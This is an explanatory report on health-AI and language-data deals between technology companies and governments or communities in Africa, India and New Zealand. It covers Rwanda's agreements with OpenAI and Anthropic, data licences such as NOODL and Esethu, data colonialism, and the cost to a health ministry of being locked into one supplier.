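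### Why Rwanda signed again

The main reason Rwanda's government gives for using AI in health care is a shortage of staff. Nsanzimana told Kagina that the country had one caregiver per 1,000 patients, against a World Health Organization minimum of four, and that "you can't train people overnight". He said one radiologist might take three months to read the CT scans of 1,000 people, and AI could cut this to a day.

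If the radiologist still had to check every scan, an eight-hour day would allow about 29 seconds for each. Nsanzimana also said that humans would always be necessary. A realistic saving would have to leave them enough time to catch the software's mistakes.

The government also has economic reasons for these agreements. In 2020 Clare Akamanzi, then head of the Development Board, welcomed Babyl as an investment that would build skills and a "knowledge-based economy". The national AI policy aims to make the country "Africa's AI Lab" (OECD). Rwanda offers companies quick government decisions and a health system small enough for a national trial, and hopes to gain skills and further investment in return.

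Foreign aid had also become less reliable by 2026. The OpenAI programme came about a year after USAID closed (Adegoke, 2026, *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*).

### Horizon1000

OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced Horizon1000 in January 2026. They committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, and aim to reach 1,000 primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028 (OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026)). The programme starts in Rwanda and later extends to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria. More than 50 Rwandan clinics are to test the AI tools, according to Africanews' *Rwanda to test AI-powered technology in clinics* (2026).

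The tools are meant to help staff with patient intake, triage, follow-up and referrals, and to provide medical information in local languages (GeekWire). Andrew Muhire, a senior official at Rwanda's health ministry, said the tools should strengthen clinical judgment, not replace it.

The budget averages $50,000 per clinic. OpenAI does not say how much of that is cash and how much is its own technology, so a clinic could receive far less than $50,000 in money or equipment. The Gates Foundation has also given $2.2 million to the Kigali company eFiche to apply AI in Rwandan primary care (Gates Foundation's *eFiche Limited* (2025)). That grant may or may not be part of Horizon1000.

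In its announcement of Horizon1000, OpenAI does not say who will hold patients' data, whether anyone may train a model on it, who will pay after 2028, or how a ministry could switch to another supplier. It also does not describe data as something Rwanda gives in return, so calling Horizon1000 aid in exchange for data is a guess.

Some patient information will probably reach the model anyway, because a triage tool has to process a patient's complaint. The provider can delete the complaint and the reply once the model has answered, whereas training would require keeping the text and using it to adjust the model's weights. A contract can therefore allow the provider to process patient information but forbid training on it.

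OpenAI and Anthropic have both told business customers in the past that they do not train on customer data by default. If Rwanda's clinics have that protection, the risk is much smaller than critics of health data deals might expect. But neither company confirmed in its announcement that the protection applies, and either could change its default unless the contract prevents it.

### The Anthropic memorandum

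Anthropic signed a three-year memorandum of understanding with Rwanda in February 2026, its first with an African government to cover several sectors. Anthropic promised to support the health ministry's plan to eliminate cervical cancer by 2027 and its work to reduce malaria and maternal deaths. The company did not describe any particular health tool, so it is hard to tell what Claude would do in a clinic.

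Under the more concrete terms of the package, government developers get Claude, the programming tool Claude Code, training, and API credits (prepaid use of the model by other software). The memorandum also formalises a November 2025 education partnership, which includes 2,000 Claude Pro licences for teachers, AI training for public servants, and a learning assistant called Chidi. The training company ALX is helping to deploy Chidi in eight African countries.

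In *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI for health*, Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation gives much the same list and promises "strong country ownership". Neither side's page specifies who holds the data, whether it can be used to train a model, what happens when the credits run out, or how Rwanda can leave the partnership. George (2026), in *Without an Exit Plan, AI Partnerships Risk Becoming the New Tied Aid*, points out the same gaps in Anthropic's announcement.

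The rules on data may differ between parts of the deal, because technology companies often treat personal subscriptions and business customers differently. A teacher who pastes pupils' essays into Claude Pro may not have the same protection as a ministry whose software calls Claude through the API. It is unclear whether Claude will process any patient records in the health part of the deal.

Critics sometimes claim more than the public evidence supports. Sofi (2026), in *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda's Government. But Who is Accountable?*, writes that the health ministry is designing its workflows around Anthropic's model and that the agreement lacks certain disclosure provisions. But two weeks earlier, Harris (2026), in *Is Anthropic building Rwanda's AI future — or its dependence?*, reported that the details had not been shared. Sofi has a stronger basis for asking who would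 be accountable if Anthropic raised its prices or retired a model that the government relied on.

Sofi also describes the memorandum as non-binding. If so, Rwanda can probably withdraw without a legal penalty, and Anthropic can probably stop providing credits.

How hard it would be for Rwanda to leave Anthropic depends on what its developers build. A program written with Claude Code is ordinary software, which keeps running after the government stops paying Anthropic. A health assistant that sends every question to Claude stops working when the credits run out, unless the government pays or connects it to another model. Rwanda would then have to repeat its tests with the new model, especially on questions in Kinyarwanda. It could make switching easier by keeping its prompts, test questions and patient records in its own systems now, in formats that other suppliers can use.

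Ayantola Alayande, a researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance, told Harris that the partnership was about adoption "rather than building local capacity". Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought it could keep Rwanda from falling further behind, but cautioned that the country should make sure Anthropic does not misuse its data. Both may be right, since training can give developers useful skills and also get them used to one company's product.

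### Have such tools helped African patients?

The best-known evidence on Babyl is about its doctors and nurses. In a study summarised by Vota, researchers used standardised patients, people trained to present the same complaint to different clinicians. Babyl's clinicians, who consulted by phone, prescribed 15% to 40% fewer unnecessary drugs, ordered about 70% fewer unnecessary laboratory tests, and gathered more information in consultations that were 30% shorter. The study did not test Babyl's AI symptom checker separately, so the results don't show that it was responsible.

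OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, ran a more direct test of AI in 2025. Their tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o model inside the clinics' electronic record system. As a clinician filled in a patient's record, the tool checked the entries and showed a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician had to look at problems marked red before moving on, but still made the decision.

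The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics and compared clinicians who had the tool with colleagues who did not. In a sample of visits reviewed by independent doctors, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

This is good evidence that a general model can help in an African clinic without first training on a national database. But the study found no significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. Reviewers judged care from written records, so some of the gain could reflect better notes instead of better care. OpenAI also had an interest in a good result. Penda's clinics already had working computers and electronic records, which many rural health centres in Rwanda may lack.

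Researchers in Rwanda have designed a safer way to test models before using them. *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers*, from the global health organisation PATH, describes a "silent" trial with community health workers, the local volunteers and staff who give basic care in villages. Models such as GPT-4, Gemini and Claude receive health questions in Kinyarwanda, but the workers never see the answers, so a wrong one cannot affect a patient. Such a trial can measure how accurate the answers are, but not whether a health worker would follow them or whether patients would recover faster.

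Bilal Mateen, PATH's chief AI officer, expected the trial to produce "the critical data assets needed to deliver a best-in-class product". His statement links Rwandan data to better AI more openly than anything in the Babylon, OpenAI or Anthropic announcements. Much of the data's value comes from its language, since developers can find plenty of medical text in English but very few real questions from health workers in Kinyarwanda.

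## Language data: corporate partnerships, free services and community licences

Kinyarwanda is one of more than 2,000 African languages, and few of them have much text online. A developer that needs more language data can pay for recordings, use what people type into its products, or accept the conditions of a community that already holds the data.

### How far models lag

The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compares several language models on AfroBench-Lite, a set of seven tasks in 14 African languages. Every model did better in English than its average across the African languages. Translation into African languages was especially hard. However, Google's Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. A model can often guess a topic from a few familiar words, but translation requires it to write the language correctly.

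Gemini 2.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which did relatively well, are both well over a year old, so newer models have probably narrowed the gap. The researchers also compared each language's results with the amount of text it has in FineWeb2, a large collection of web pages, and linked the disparities partly to scarce data. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of text, because languages with more of it also tend to have more speakers and a standard spelling.

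*The African Languages Lab* (2025) describes a project that collected 19 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of existing text in 40 languages, whereas developers train large models on trillions. Amharic had 2.94 billion tokens, about 27 times as many as Bambara, which is widely spoken in Mali and had 109 million. Luganda had little text but 1,728 hours of speech recordings, more than Swahili.

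Searching the web more thoroughly would not help much with languages that are mostly spoken or have no standard spelling, and some online text is legally restricted. Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, had relied on JW300, a collection of translated Jehovah's Witnesses publications. Melissa Omino, a Kenyan legal scholar, recounts in *The NOODL license* that the network was mining text to build tools for African problems. OPUS, an online library of translated texts, removed JW300 after a legal audit confirmed that the collection violated the publisher's terms of service.

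Van Gassen's *Open but Incompatible* (2026), an audit of over twenty families of African-language collections, documents other problems. A developer cannot publish a dataset that combines material under two common Creative Commons licences, one requiring users to share changes on the same terms and the other barring commercial use. Of the 405 web links behind a collection of Congolese radio, 402 no longer work.

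### Orange, OpenAI and Meta

In November 2024 the French telecoms company Orange announced a project with OpenAI and Meta on Wolof and Pulaar, which about 22 million people speak in West Africa. According to TechAfrica News (2024), the long-term aim was for AI models to recognise all the African languages of the 18 countries where Orange operates in the region.

Reports differ on who would do the training. According to TechCentral's *OpenAI, Meta and Orange to collaborate on AI models for African languages* (2024), OpenAI and Meta would train AI on African languages. Semafor reports that Orange's project would fine-tune OpenAI's speech-to-text model, Whisper, and Meta's text model, Llama. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, specialised set of data.

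Who trains the models determines who gets the recordings. Anyone can download OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's Llama, so Orange could retrain its own copies without sending Wolof speech to either American company. If OpenAI and Meta did the training, they would get the data too.

Orange promised a free licence for health and education uses. *Orange Backs Local Language AI for Public Services in Africa* (Okeke, 2025) reports that by August 2025 the company was piloting a voice assistant for Wolof speakers and planned to make its models free for non-commercial use. A Senegalese start-up that wanted to charge customers would then need separate permission. None of these reports gives the hours of speech, the owner of the data or an error rate, so we cannot tell whether Wolof speakers have gained a better model.

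### WAXAL

Google's WAXAL project, named after the Wolof word for "speaking", is much better documented. In *WAXAL* (2026), Diack, Nelson and colleagues describe speech in 27 sub-Saharan languages that together have more than 100 million speakers. Makerere University in Uganda, the University of Ghana and three other African organisations collected the recordings between 2021 and 2024. According to Google's *Introducing WAXAL*, the first version, released in February 2026, contained 11,000 hours in 21 languages.

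Most of the collection comes from people describing pictures in their own language, which produces more natural speech than reading aloud. This part has about 14,100 hours in 19 languages, but local experts have transcribed only about 2,340 of them. Another 247 hours are studio recordings by 103 voice actors, for building synthetic voices in 15 languages or varieties.

Developers measure speech recognition by its word error rate (WER):

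WER = (words replaced + words left out + words added) ÷ words actually spoken

The rate can exceed 100% because a model may add words that nobody said. Diack and colleagues fine-tuned three models on WAXAL and tested them on speakers who were not in the training data.

| Model | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n 2B (Google) | 98% | 43% |
| Whisper large-v3 (OpenAI) | 123% | 51% |
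| MMS-1B (Meta) | 51% | 42% |

These are large gains, and they are more direct evidence that new data helped than anything available on CloudWalk's or Babylon's systems. Meta's model probably gained more than the table suggests. Its "before" figure covers only 17 languages, because it had no ready-made version for Dagbani or Ikposo, while the "after" figure covers all 19. Its error rates on those two were 48% and 76%. Without them, the "after" average is:

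(19 × 42.3% − 47.5% − 75.7%) ÷ 17 ≈ 40%

On the same 17 languages, errors therefore fell by about 22%, compared with the 17% that Diack and colleagues report.

Models fine-tuned on WAXAL also improved on recordings from other projects. Whisper's error rate on Lingala sentences from Wikipedia fell from 83% to 28%. This suggests the gains do not depend on WAXAL's own microphones and picture prompts.

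Even so, the best average is about four errors for every ten words. That may be tolerable when a farmer asks about rain, if the important words are transcribed correctly, but it would be dangerous in a dictated prescription. Error rates also depend on the model. After fine-tuning on Malagasy, Whisper got stuck repeating syllables and had an error rate of 106%, while Gemma's was 23%.

Google says its partners own the data. In TechCabal's *How Google wants to teach AI Africa's 2,000 languages*, Abdoulaye Diack, who manages the project, says Google "mostly provided guidance and funding". According to the paper, the data is licensed under CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone copy it, change it and sell products based on it if they credit the source. Ownership therefore gives the partners credit but little control, because they have already given everyone, including Google, permission to use the recordings.

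The licence is also unclear. Van Gassen found that WAXAL's page on Hugging Face, the site that hosts it, contradicts the paper's CC BY claim. A company that relies on the paper alone could unknowingly breach a partner's terms.

According to Diack and colleagues, all speakers gave informed consent to a release for research under a permissive licence. The team removed personal details, but acknowledges that an accent can still reveal something about a speaker's background. As with Sony's face images, nobody can recall downloaded copies, and there were more than 4,000 downloads within days of the launch.

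Many of these may have gone to small developers. In Ghana, a related collection of over 5,000 hours of speech has already supported a maternal health chatbot in local languages. Google can also use WAXAL in Search and Gemini, but it gets no exclusive rights to the data. These terms are much better for the suppliers than CloudWalk's, under which the company would have improved its recogniser with faces that no Zimbabwean competitor could obtain.

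### The Anthropic and Gates Foundation programme

In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation pledged $200 million over four years for health, education and other work. Anthropic's half is staff support and credits for its Claude models, and the foundation provides grants, programme design and expertise, according to Reuters' *Anthropic, Gates Foundation launch $200 million partnership for AI in health, education* (2026).

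The partners will spend some of this money on richer datasets in African languages, according to Quartz (2026), citing Reuters. Janet Zhou, a director at the foundation, said the datasets would be openly available so that other developers could improve their models. In its own announcement, Anthropic promises public datasets and benchmarks but does not mention African languages.

In May the partners did not say how many hours of speech the datasets would contain, who would own them or what licence would apply, and there is no measured gain yet. The foundation's earlier African Next Voices project had produced 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages by late 2025, which gives an idea of what such a programme can deliver. If the new datasets are truly public, Anthropic's competitors will get them on the same terms as Anthropic. This differs from the company's memorandum with Rwanda, which gives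 the government access to Claude.

"Openly available" data could still come under several kinds of licence. CC0, the most permissive, does not require users to credit the speakers. Other licences require users to share their changes or forbid them to sell the result. Speakers asked to record an hour of Hausa should know beforehand which terms will apply.

### Free subscriptions in India

Some companies collect language data as a by-product of giving people a service. In July 2025 the AI search company Perplexity and the Indian telecoms operator Airtel offered Airtel's roughly 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity Pro. In October Google and Reliance Jio, Airtel's main rival, announced 18 free months of Google's AI Pro plan for Jio customers, starting with those aged 18 to 25. In November OpenAI began offering a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheaper paid plan, to people in India who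 signed up during a promotional period.

The terms of all three services allowed some training on what users type. OpenAI may use conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts to improve its models unless the user turns this off. Google's default setting for adults lets it use Gemini conversations to develop its AI, and human reviewers read some of them. Perplexity users must also switch off a setting to opt out.

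OpenAI, Google and Perplexity presented the offers as a way to widen access to AI in a large and fast-growing market. None of them cited collecting Indian-language data as a reason. Commentators inferred that motive from the size of the giveaway, its terms and the companies' need for new data.

The inference is reasonable because even a modest number of users can produce a lot of text. If 100,000 people each typed 100 words a day in one language, they would write 3.65 billion words in a year, more than the 2.94 billion tokens that the African Languages Lab gathered for Amharic. Unlike web pages, conversations also show which answers people correct or ask about again.

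But the companies apply much the same terms on using data for training to personal accounts in countries where people pay. The free offer mainly adds users, who are also valuable as future subscribers. The telecoms companies had their own reason to take part, since a free AI plan may stop customers from switching networks. Many Indians also type in English, or write Hindi in the Latin alphabet, so the companies would collect less text in Tamil or Odia script than the number of users suggests.

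Indian users can refuse training and keep the subscription, so their choice is freer than that of World's recruits, who had to agree to AI training to get their tokens. Still, because training is on by default, many users are included without ever having considered the question. The companies could ask each new user directly, in the user's own language. They have not published error rates that would show whether these conversations improved any Indian-language model.

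### Guardianship: Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media, a radio and technology charity that belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, shows that a community can gather data quickly without a technology company in charge. It collected more than 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days, according to *Kaitiakitanga*. *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) cites a Time magazine report that Te Hiku Media's speech recogniser is 92% accurate and outperforms similar attempts by large technology companies. The 92% figure cannot be compared with WAXAL's error rates because the languages and tests differ.

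Large companies tried to buy the rights to Te Hiku's work, but it refused. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, objected that the companies wanted to "sell our language back to us as a service", Gazibara reports in *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights*.

Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License* is based on guardianship (*kaitiakitanga* in Māori). People who record themselves in Te Hiku's Rongo pronunciation app agree to a version of the licence that makes Te Hiku the guardian of their recordings. Te Hiku may use the recordings to improve its own pronunciation and speech recognition models, but only for purposes that fit Māori customs and values and help to revive the language.

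Under the terms for its transcription tool, Kaituhi, by contrast, whoever uploads a recording remains its guardian and decides who else in their organisation can see it. Users may not build Māori datasets or language models with the tool. Without this ban, a company could upload thousands of hours of Māori radio, collect the transcripts and train a rival model on them.

The licence is also meant to build Māori skills and return benefits to the people who supplied the data (Mahelona, 2022, *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*). Terms such as "values" leave Te Hiku a lot of discretion. That suits an organisation that knows its community, but a company wanting to build a Māori product would have to negotiate instead of reading a list of permitted uses.

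These restrictions have helped Te Hiku get more data. In 2024 the public broadcaster RNZ gave it access to archive recordings on condition that nobody profited from the access or reused the material beyond what the two organisations had agreed (RNZ, 2024). RNZ could hardly have set those conditions if Te Hiku let anyone download and sell its data.

### The Nwulite Obodo licence

Te Hiku decides case by case. Omino and Chijioke Okorie, a law professor at the University of Pretoria, wanted a standard licence that any African dataset owner could use without a lawyer. They and colleagues published the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) in 2024. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* explains its main clauses.

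Under the definitions, a developing country is one that the World Bank does not class as high-income. Citizens and residents of these countries may use, change and share the data for free if they credit the source and put any modified version under the same terms.

Users from high-income countries must provide a benefit before they start using the data. The dataset's owner chooses the benefit, which could be money, access to computers, training or a share in the work. Anyone who sends the data abroad must check where the recipient is based.

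The licence ends automatically when a user breaks its terms, but the user can restore it by correcting the breach within 30 days. If a country becomes high-income, its users have five years to adapt before they face liability.

A separate form, the split sheet, records who contributed what. The contributors agree on their percentages at the start so they can divide any later payment without arguing over who did the work.

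According to *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025), African users may sell products based on the data only outside Africa and other developing countries. A start-up in Kisumu could therefore sell a Dholuo transcription service in London but not in Kenya, which seems strange for a licence meant to help local developers.

Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL*, found no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), which presents a Setswana dataset, describes the same licence as allowing non-commercial research and requiring commercial users to contact the creators. Okorie and Omino should settle this in the licence's text, since guessing is too risky for a small company.

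The division by country has other gaps. In April 2026 Tarkowski noted that China counted as a developing country, so its AI companies did not owe the payment that American ones did. If the World Bank reclassified China, its companies would still have the five-year grace period.

The licence has had little use so far. The first dataset licensed under it was DhoNam, a collection of speech in Dholuo, which about 5 million Kenyans speak. Lilian Wanzare of Maseno University led the work, and people who helped create the dataset chose the licence in workshops. In April, Tarkowski knew of no other dataset under the licence. The Setswana team released theirs under it in May.

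### The Esethu licence

Lelapa AI, a South African laboratory, adapted the idea because it thought the distinction between rich and developing countries was the wrong one. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu et al., 2025) presents the laboratory's Esethu licence, which distinguishes between Africa and everywhere else. Researchers can use the data for free. African companies can too, including for commercial products, but companies from outside Africa pay a fee.

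The licence requires the owners to spend that income on new recordings in the same language, through a local partner, which creates more paid work for speakers and transcribers. The people who made the original recordings do not necessarily get a dividend, but a speaker who is hired again benefits much sooner than someone waiting for a royalty.

The team tried this with isiXhosa, a South African language with about 19 million first- and second-language speakers. Eight people read articles from a government magazine aloud. The team projected that fees could expand the collection from 10 to 893 hours in a year.

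Their stated assumptions do not seem to support that. They start with monthly income of 1% of what the first recordings cost and raise it by 20% each quarter. Over a year this gives:

3 × (1% + 1.2% + 1.44% + 1.73%) ≈ 16% of the original cost

If new recordings cost as much per hour as the first ten hours did, this would pay for about 1.6 more hours. Reaching 893 hours would take far more customers or far cheaper recordings. The framework may still be a fair way to divide income, but it does not yet show where enough income will come from.

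### Who can speak for a language?

Each of these licences depends on someone having the right to set conditions. Okorie and Omino base that right on copyright, contracts, confidentiality and technical controls. Copyright may protect a recording or transcript, but it does not protect a language's words and grammar. In countries where developers can legally train on copyrighted works without permission, a contract that users accept before downloading will protect a community better than a notice on an open page.

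Enforcement is harder, because a company that trained on DhoNam without paying would leave few traces in its model. Tarkowski doubts whether communities have a practical remedy. A trusted institution would have to manage access and watch for breaches, and the licence may not bring in enough money to pay for this work.

Speakers of the same language can also disagree. In a 2025 debate summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems*, Omino distinguished the people who keep a language alive from those who create a dataset, and argued that communities should own their data instead of merely consenting to its use. The DhoNam workshops consulted people who had worked on the dataset, not all 5 million Dholuo speakers. Speakers who want a free Dholuo assistant as soon as possible also have a legitimate interest, even if those who recorded the speech would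 rather make Google pay.

One answer is that the people who made the recordings should decide how others use them, but not how anyone else uses the language. That would leave other speakers free to record their own voices and give them away, which would limit what the first group can charge.

### Does open release help the right people?

Okorie and Omino argue that offering data to everyone on the same terms produces unequal results. In one of their scenarios, African researchers build a collection in 20 languages, and the funder insists on releasing it under CC0. A global technology company soon sells a translation tool based on the collection at a price the contributors' schools cannot afford. The scenario draws on conversations with African researchers, but its characters are fictional, and Okorie and Omino do not name a company that did this.

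Adjovi, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data*, point out that companies have trained large models on community datasets such as Masakhane's, while outsiders can access what those models have learned only through paid services. The researchers tried to extract Hausa and Fongbe text from the models with prompts.

Creative Commons (2026), the organisation behind the most common open licences, accepts that its licences cannot prevent this kind of reuse and notes that research funders often require them. Tarkowski adds that a large company can release a product before local developers have raised the money to train a model, and so take the market that the data was supposed to open up.

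Local developers also depend on openness. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group, built two models with strong comprehension of most Ugandan languages by fine-tuning Qwen 3, which the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download. Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sunflower* that the leading models serve the languages with the most speakers first, so a regional team can cover a country like Uganda more efficiently. If Alibaba had charged users outside China for Qwen, much as the Esethu licence charges companies outside Africa for data, Sunbird might not have been able to afford it.

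Charging could also harm speakers, because a company that expects little revenue from a small language may skip it instead of paying, leaving them with a model that works badly in their language. A fee is less likely to deter companies from a language with 80 million speakers, such as Hausa. Communities with little commercial leverage might do better to ask for something less expensive for a company than a fee, such as a downloadable version of the improved model or published error rates for their language.

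A community also cannot set terms for data that companies can get elsewhere. Dholuo speakers have contributed to Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection, which releases recordings under CC0. *Building low-resource African language corpora* (2025) encourages developers to use those recordings without restriction. WAXAL also includes Dholuo studio recordings. A company that does not want to pay for DhoNam can start with these recordings, so DhoNam's contributors can charge only for what their own recordings add.

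## Whether these deals make countries dependent

A company gains limited power over Dholuo speakers by holding some of their recordings, because they can record more whenever they like. A health ministry is in a weaker position once its patient records, clinics and staff all rely on one foreign company's system. Critics argue that many data-for-technology deals create this kind of dependence, with the supplier owning the model and the country paying to use it.

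### Data colonialism

The best-known version of this argument is the theory of data colonialism, which the communication scholars Couldry and Mejias set out in *Data colonialism* (2018). In *Making data colonialism liveable* (2019), they write that they do not mean the term as a metaphor. They see the long-term function of colonialism as taking resources, making the taking seem normal, and so supplying the wealth that industrial capitalism needed. They think companies now do the same with everyday life, organising it so that ordinary activity keeps producing data. In *Today's colonial "data grab" is deepening global inequalities* (2024), they compare the process to a land grab.

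Couldry and Mejias reject the popular comparison of data with oil because oil exists before anyone drills for it, whereas data exists only after someone has set up an app, a register or a camera. CloudWalk fits this account, since its cameras and its help with a national database would have created the data it wanted. Couldry and Mejias also have little faith in individual consent. A person who deletes an app changes almost nothing, because companies combine data on many people and then make decisions about others who never agreed.

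*Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (Birhane, 2020) applies a similar argument to imported AI. Foreign tools may fit local needs badly. For example, mammograms do less to reduce breast cancer deaths in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients tend to be younger and to already have advanced disease when they seek care, so simpler examinations may serve them better. Imports can also crowd out local products. Birhane cites a claim that Nigeria imports 90% of the software it uses, which leaves local developers to write add-ons for foreign packages. That figure is weak evidence of dependence, since most countries import a lot of software and can often choose between suppliers.

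The theory does not explain differences between countries well. Couldry and Mejias describe a process that affects people in London as much as people in Harare, so their account does not predict which countries will be unable to leave a supplier. Birhane contrasts old colonialism, which governments led, with a new kind led by companies, though she accepts the line is fuzzy. But governments have played a large part in these deals. The US State Department negotiated the health agreements, and the Guangzhou government recommended CloudWalk to Zimbabwe.

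Other scholars object to what the theory leaves out. *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (Leslie, Katell and colleagues, 2022), a review that Birhane co-wrote, reports criticism that early research on data and justice was too focused on economics and too Western. *In Consideration of Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (Roberts and Montoya, 2023) criticises Couldry and Mejias for overlooking the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which Indigenous groups developed to govern their own data. Te Hiku Media's guardianship licence follows a similar idea.

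Roberts and Montoya also distinguish data colonialism, the taking of data, from digital colonialism, which includes control of hardware, software and networks. A country can experience one without the other. Rwanda's agreement with Anthropic may transfer no patient data and still leave government developers reliant on Claude. Zimbabwe could have given CloudWalk every face image it had on file and still bought its cameras from another company, Hikvision.

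### Free credits as tied aid

George's comparison to tied aid is narrower and easier to test. For decades, donor governments required poor countries to spend aid on the donor's own goods and services. According to the OECD's *DAC Recommendation on Untying Official Development Assistance* (2001), which donors adopted to curb the practice, tied aid can raise a project's cost by 15 to 30%. At those prices, a $10 million grant buys only what $7.7 million to $8.7 million would buy on the open market.

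George argues that AI credits can have the same effect without any requirement to buy. Credits that work with only one supplier steer a ministry towards that supplier, and the ministry then builds its data, procedures and skills around it. She calls this "de facto tying", but accepts that a ministry with free credits may still use another model.

The comparison is also limited because the 15 to 30% figure measures overpriced goods, and nobody has measured an equivalent for AI. A ministry that receives free credits has not overpaid for anything yet. But George is right that the existing safeguards do not cover these deals. The OECD recommendation applies to aid from governments, so it does not cover a company's credits, and it excludes stand-alone technical cooperation, such as much training and advice.

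### How a country loses the ability to leave

After training, the supplier has the finished model, while the country usually has only an account, which the supplier can close. The country can rarely build a rival model because, as Leslie and colleagues note, data-intensive research has high entry costs and a few organisations control most of the computing infrastructure. A ministry can avoid much of this dependence by running a model it can download, as Sunbird AI did in Uganda with a model from Alibaba. The supplier may also go out of business, as Babylon did, ending the service.

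When free credits end, the ministry has to find money for a tool that was not in its budget. By then health workers may rely on it, so shutting it down would be unpopular and possibly unsafe.

Staff also adapt their work and data to the system. Clinics enter diagnoses in the supplier's codes, nurses learn its screens, and programmers write instructions that suit its model. Most of this is necessary for the tool to work well, but each year of it makes changing suppliers more expensive.

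A country can only threaten to withhold data that the other side does not yet have. The first batch is often the most valuable to a developer because each further batch improves the model less. For example, if each doubling of the training data cuts a model's error rate by a fifth, a model with a 10% error rate after training on 100,000 patients would reach 8% with 200,000, but only about 7% with 300,000. A ministry that hands over its records before agreeing on prices therefore has less to offer in later negotiations.

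### What an export right is worth

In a hypothetical example, a health ministry uses a foreign company's AI assistant, and its health workers send 10 million questions a year. The normal price is 10 cents a question, but free credits cover it for three years. The ministry also spends $300,000 a year on its own staff and computers, whichever supplier it uses. A rival offers an equally good service at 6 cents a question.

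Switching would cost the ministry a one-time $600,000 to connect its software to the new model, retrain staff and test the answers in local languages. Without the right to export its data, the ministry would also need $2 million to re-enter patient histories and rebuild its collection of questions and corrected answers.

| Choice when the credits end | Yearly cost | One-off cost | Total over five years |
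|---|---|---|---|
| Stay with the supplier | $1.3 million | None | $6.5 million |
| Switch, with an export right | $0.9 million | $0.6 million | $5.1 million |
| Switch, without an export right | $0.9 million | $2.6 million | $7.1 million |

The ministry's yearly cost rises from $300,000 to $1.3 million when the credits run out. With an export right, it saves $1.4 million over five years by leaving. Without one, it stays because leaving would cost $600,000 more.

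The supplier can do the same sum and set its price accordingly. The most it can charge before the ministry leaves is:

highest yearly charge = rival's yearly charge + switching cost ÷ years the ministry plans ahead

With an export right: $0.6 million + $0.6 million ÷ 5 = $0.72 million

Without an export right: $0.6 million + $2.6 million ÷ 5 = $1.12 million

The export right is therefore worth $400,000 a year even if the ministry never uses it, because the supplier has to cut its $1 million charge to keep the ministry as a customer. The supplier could otherwise raise the charge.

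The credits may turn out to be worth very little. Over the eight years, a ministry that accepted them and then could not afford to leave would pay $7.4 million. It would pay $7.2 million if it had bought the rival's service from the start, with the same set-up costs, and $6 million if it had both credits and an export right.

The result depends heavily on the cost of rebuilding the data. If rebuilding cost less than $1.4 million, the ministry would gain by leaving even without an export right. A ministry with no money in the first year could not have bought the rival's service, and three free years might be worth much more to its patients than the later loss.

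### The case for accepting the deals

People whom systems misrecognise or misdiagnose today benefit from a better model, whoever owns it. An elderly Nigerian woman who sets off a false alarm at an airport has little reason to wait for Nigeria to build its own recognition system. Sub-Saharan Africa is also short of nearly 6 million health workers, by the estimate George gives, and a tool that prevents mistakes could help long before the region trains enough staff. But the AI Consult trial in Nairobi showed that a country can get some of these benefits without handing over its records.

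Birhane writes that she rejects a business model, not AI or Western technology as such. As an example of AI that helps, she cites a tool that Kenyan researcher Wayua and her team developed to diagnose disease in cassava plants.

African governments have also made their own choices in these deals. Rwanda sought foreign partners as part of an economic plan, Zimbabwe reportedly asked CloudWalk for better terms and then talked to Hikvision, and Zambia got the clauses on individual health data removed. Abebe, Kingsley and colleagues interviewed ten African data experts for *Narratives and Counternarratives on Data Sharing in Africa* (2021) and criticised "deficit narratives", which describe Africans mainly by what they lack. The paper was criticising outsiders' accounts of data sharing, but the criticism also applies to any account of dependence that treats African officials as passive.

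Refusing a deal can also hurt a country. Zimbabwe lost its American health funding after it refused one. Alternatives are also becoming scarcer. Aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, the largest yearly fall on record, according to DevelopmentAid's *International aid fell sharply in 2025, says OECD* (2026).

In health, much of the dependence is older than the data clauses. Zambia relied on the United States for most of its HIV response before anyone asked for its records, and American negotiators could use that reliance to ask for data. The aid Zambia stood to lose supports both sides of the argument, because it explains why a reasonable government might sign and also shows how little choice the government had. Zambia would still have been dependent if it had refused the data clauses, but accepting them would have added a new kind of dependence.

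### Can a country supply the same data twice?

A country that trades its data still has it, unlike one that sells its copper. The African Union's 2022 *AU Data Policy Framework* describes data as "non-rivalrous", meaning that one person's use takes nothing away from anyone else's. A ministry could therefore supply the same records to an American company, a Chinese one and a local university. This is the best reason to doubt that one bad deal ruins a country's prospects.

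But an exclusive contract prevents the seller from selling the same data to other companies. Even without one, the first company to train on the data may win the hospital contracts, and a second company will then pay less for data that no longer gives it a lead. The price may fall to nothing if the first buyer publishes the data.

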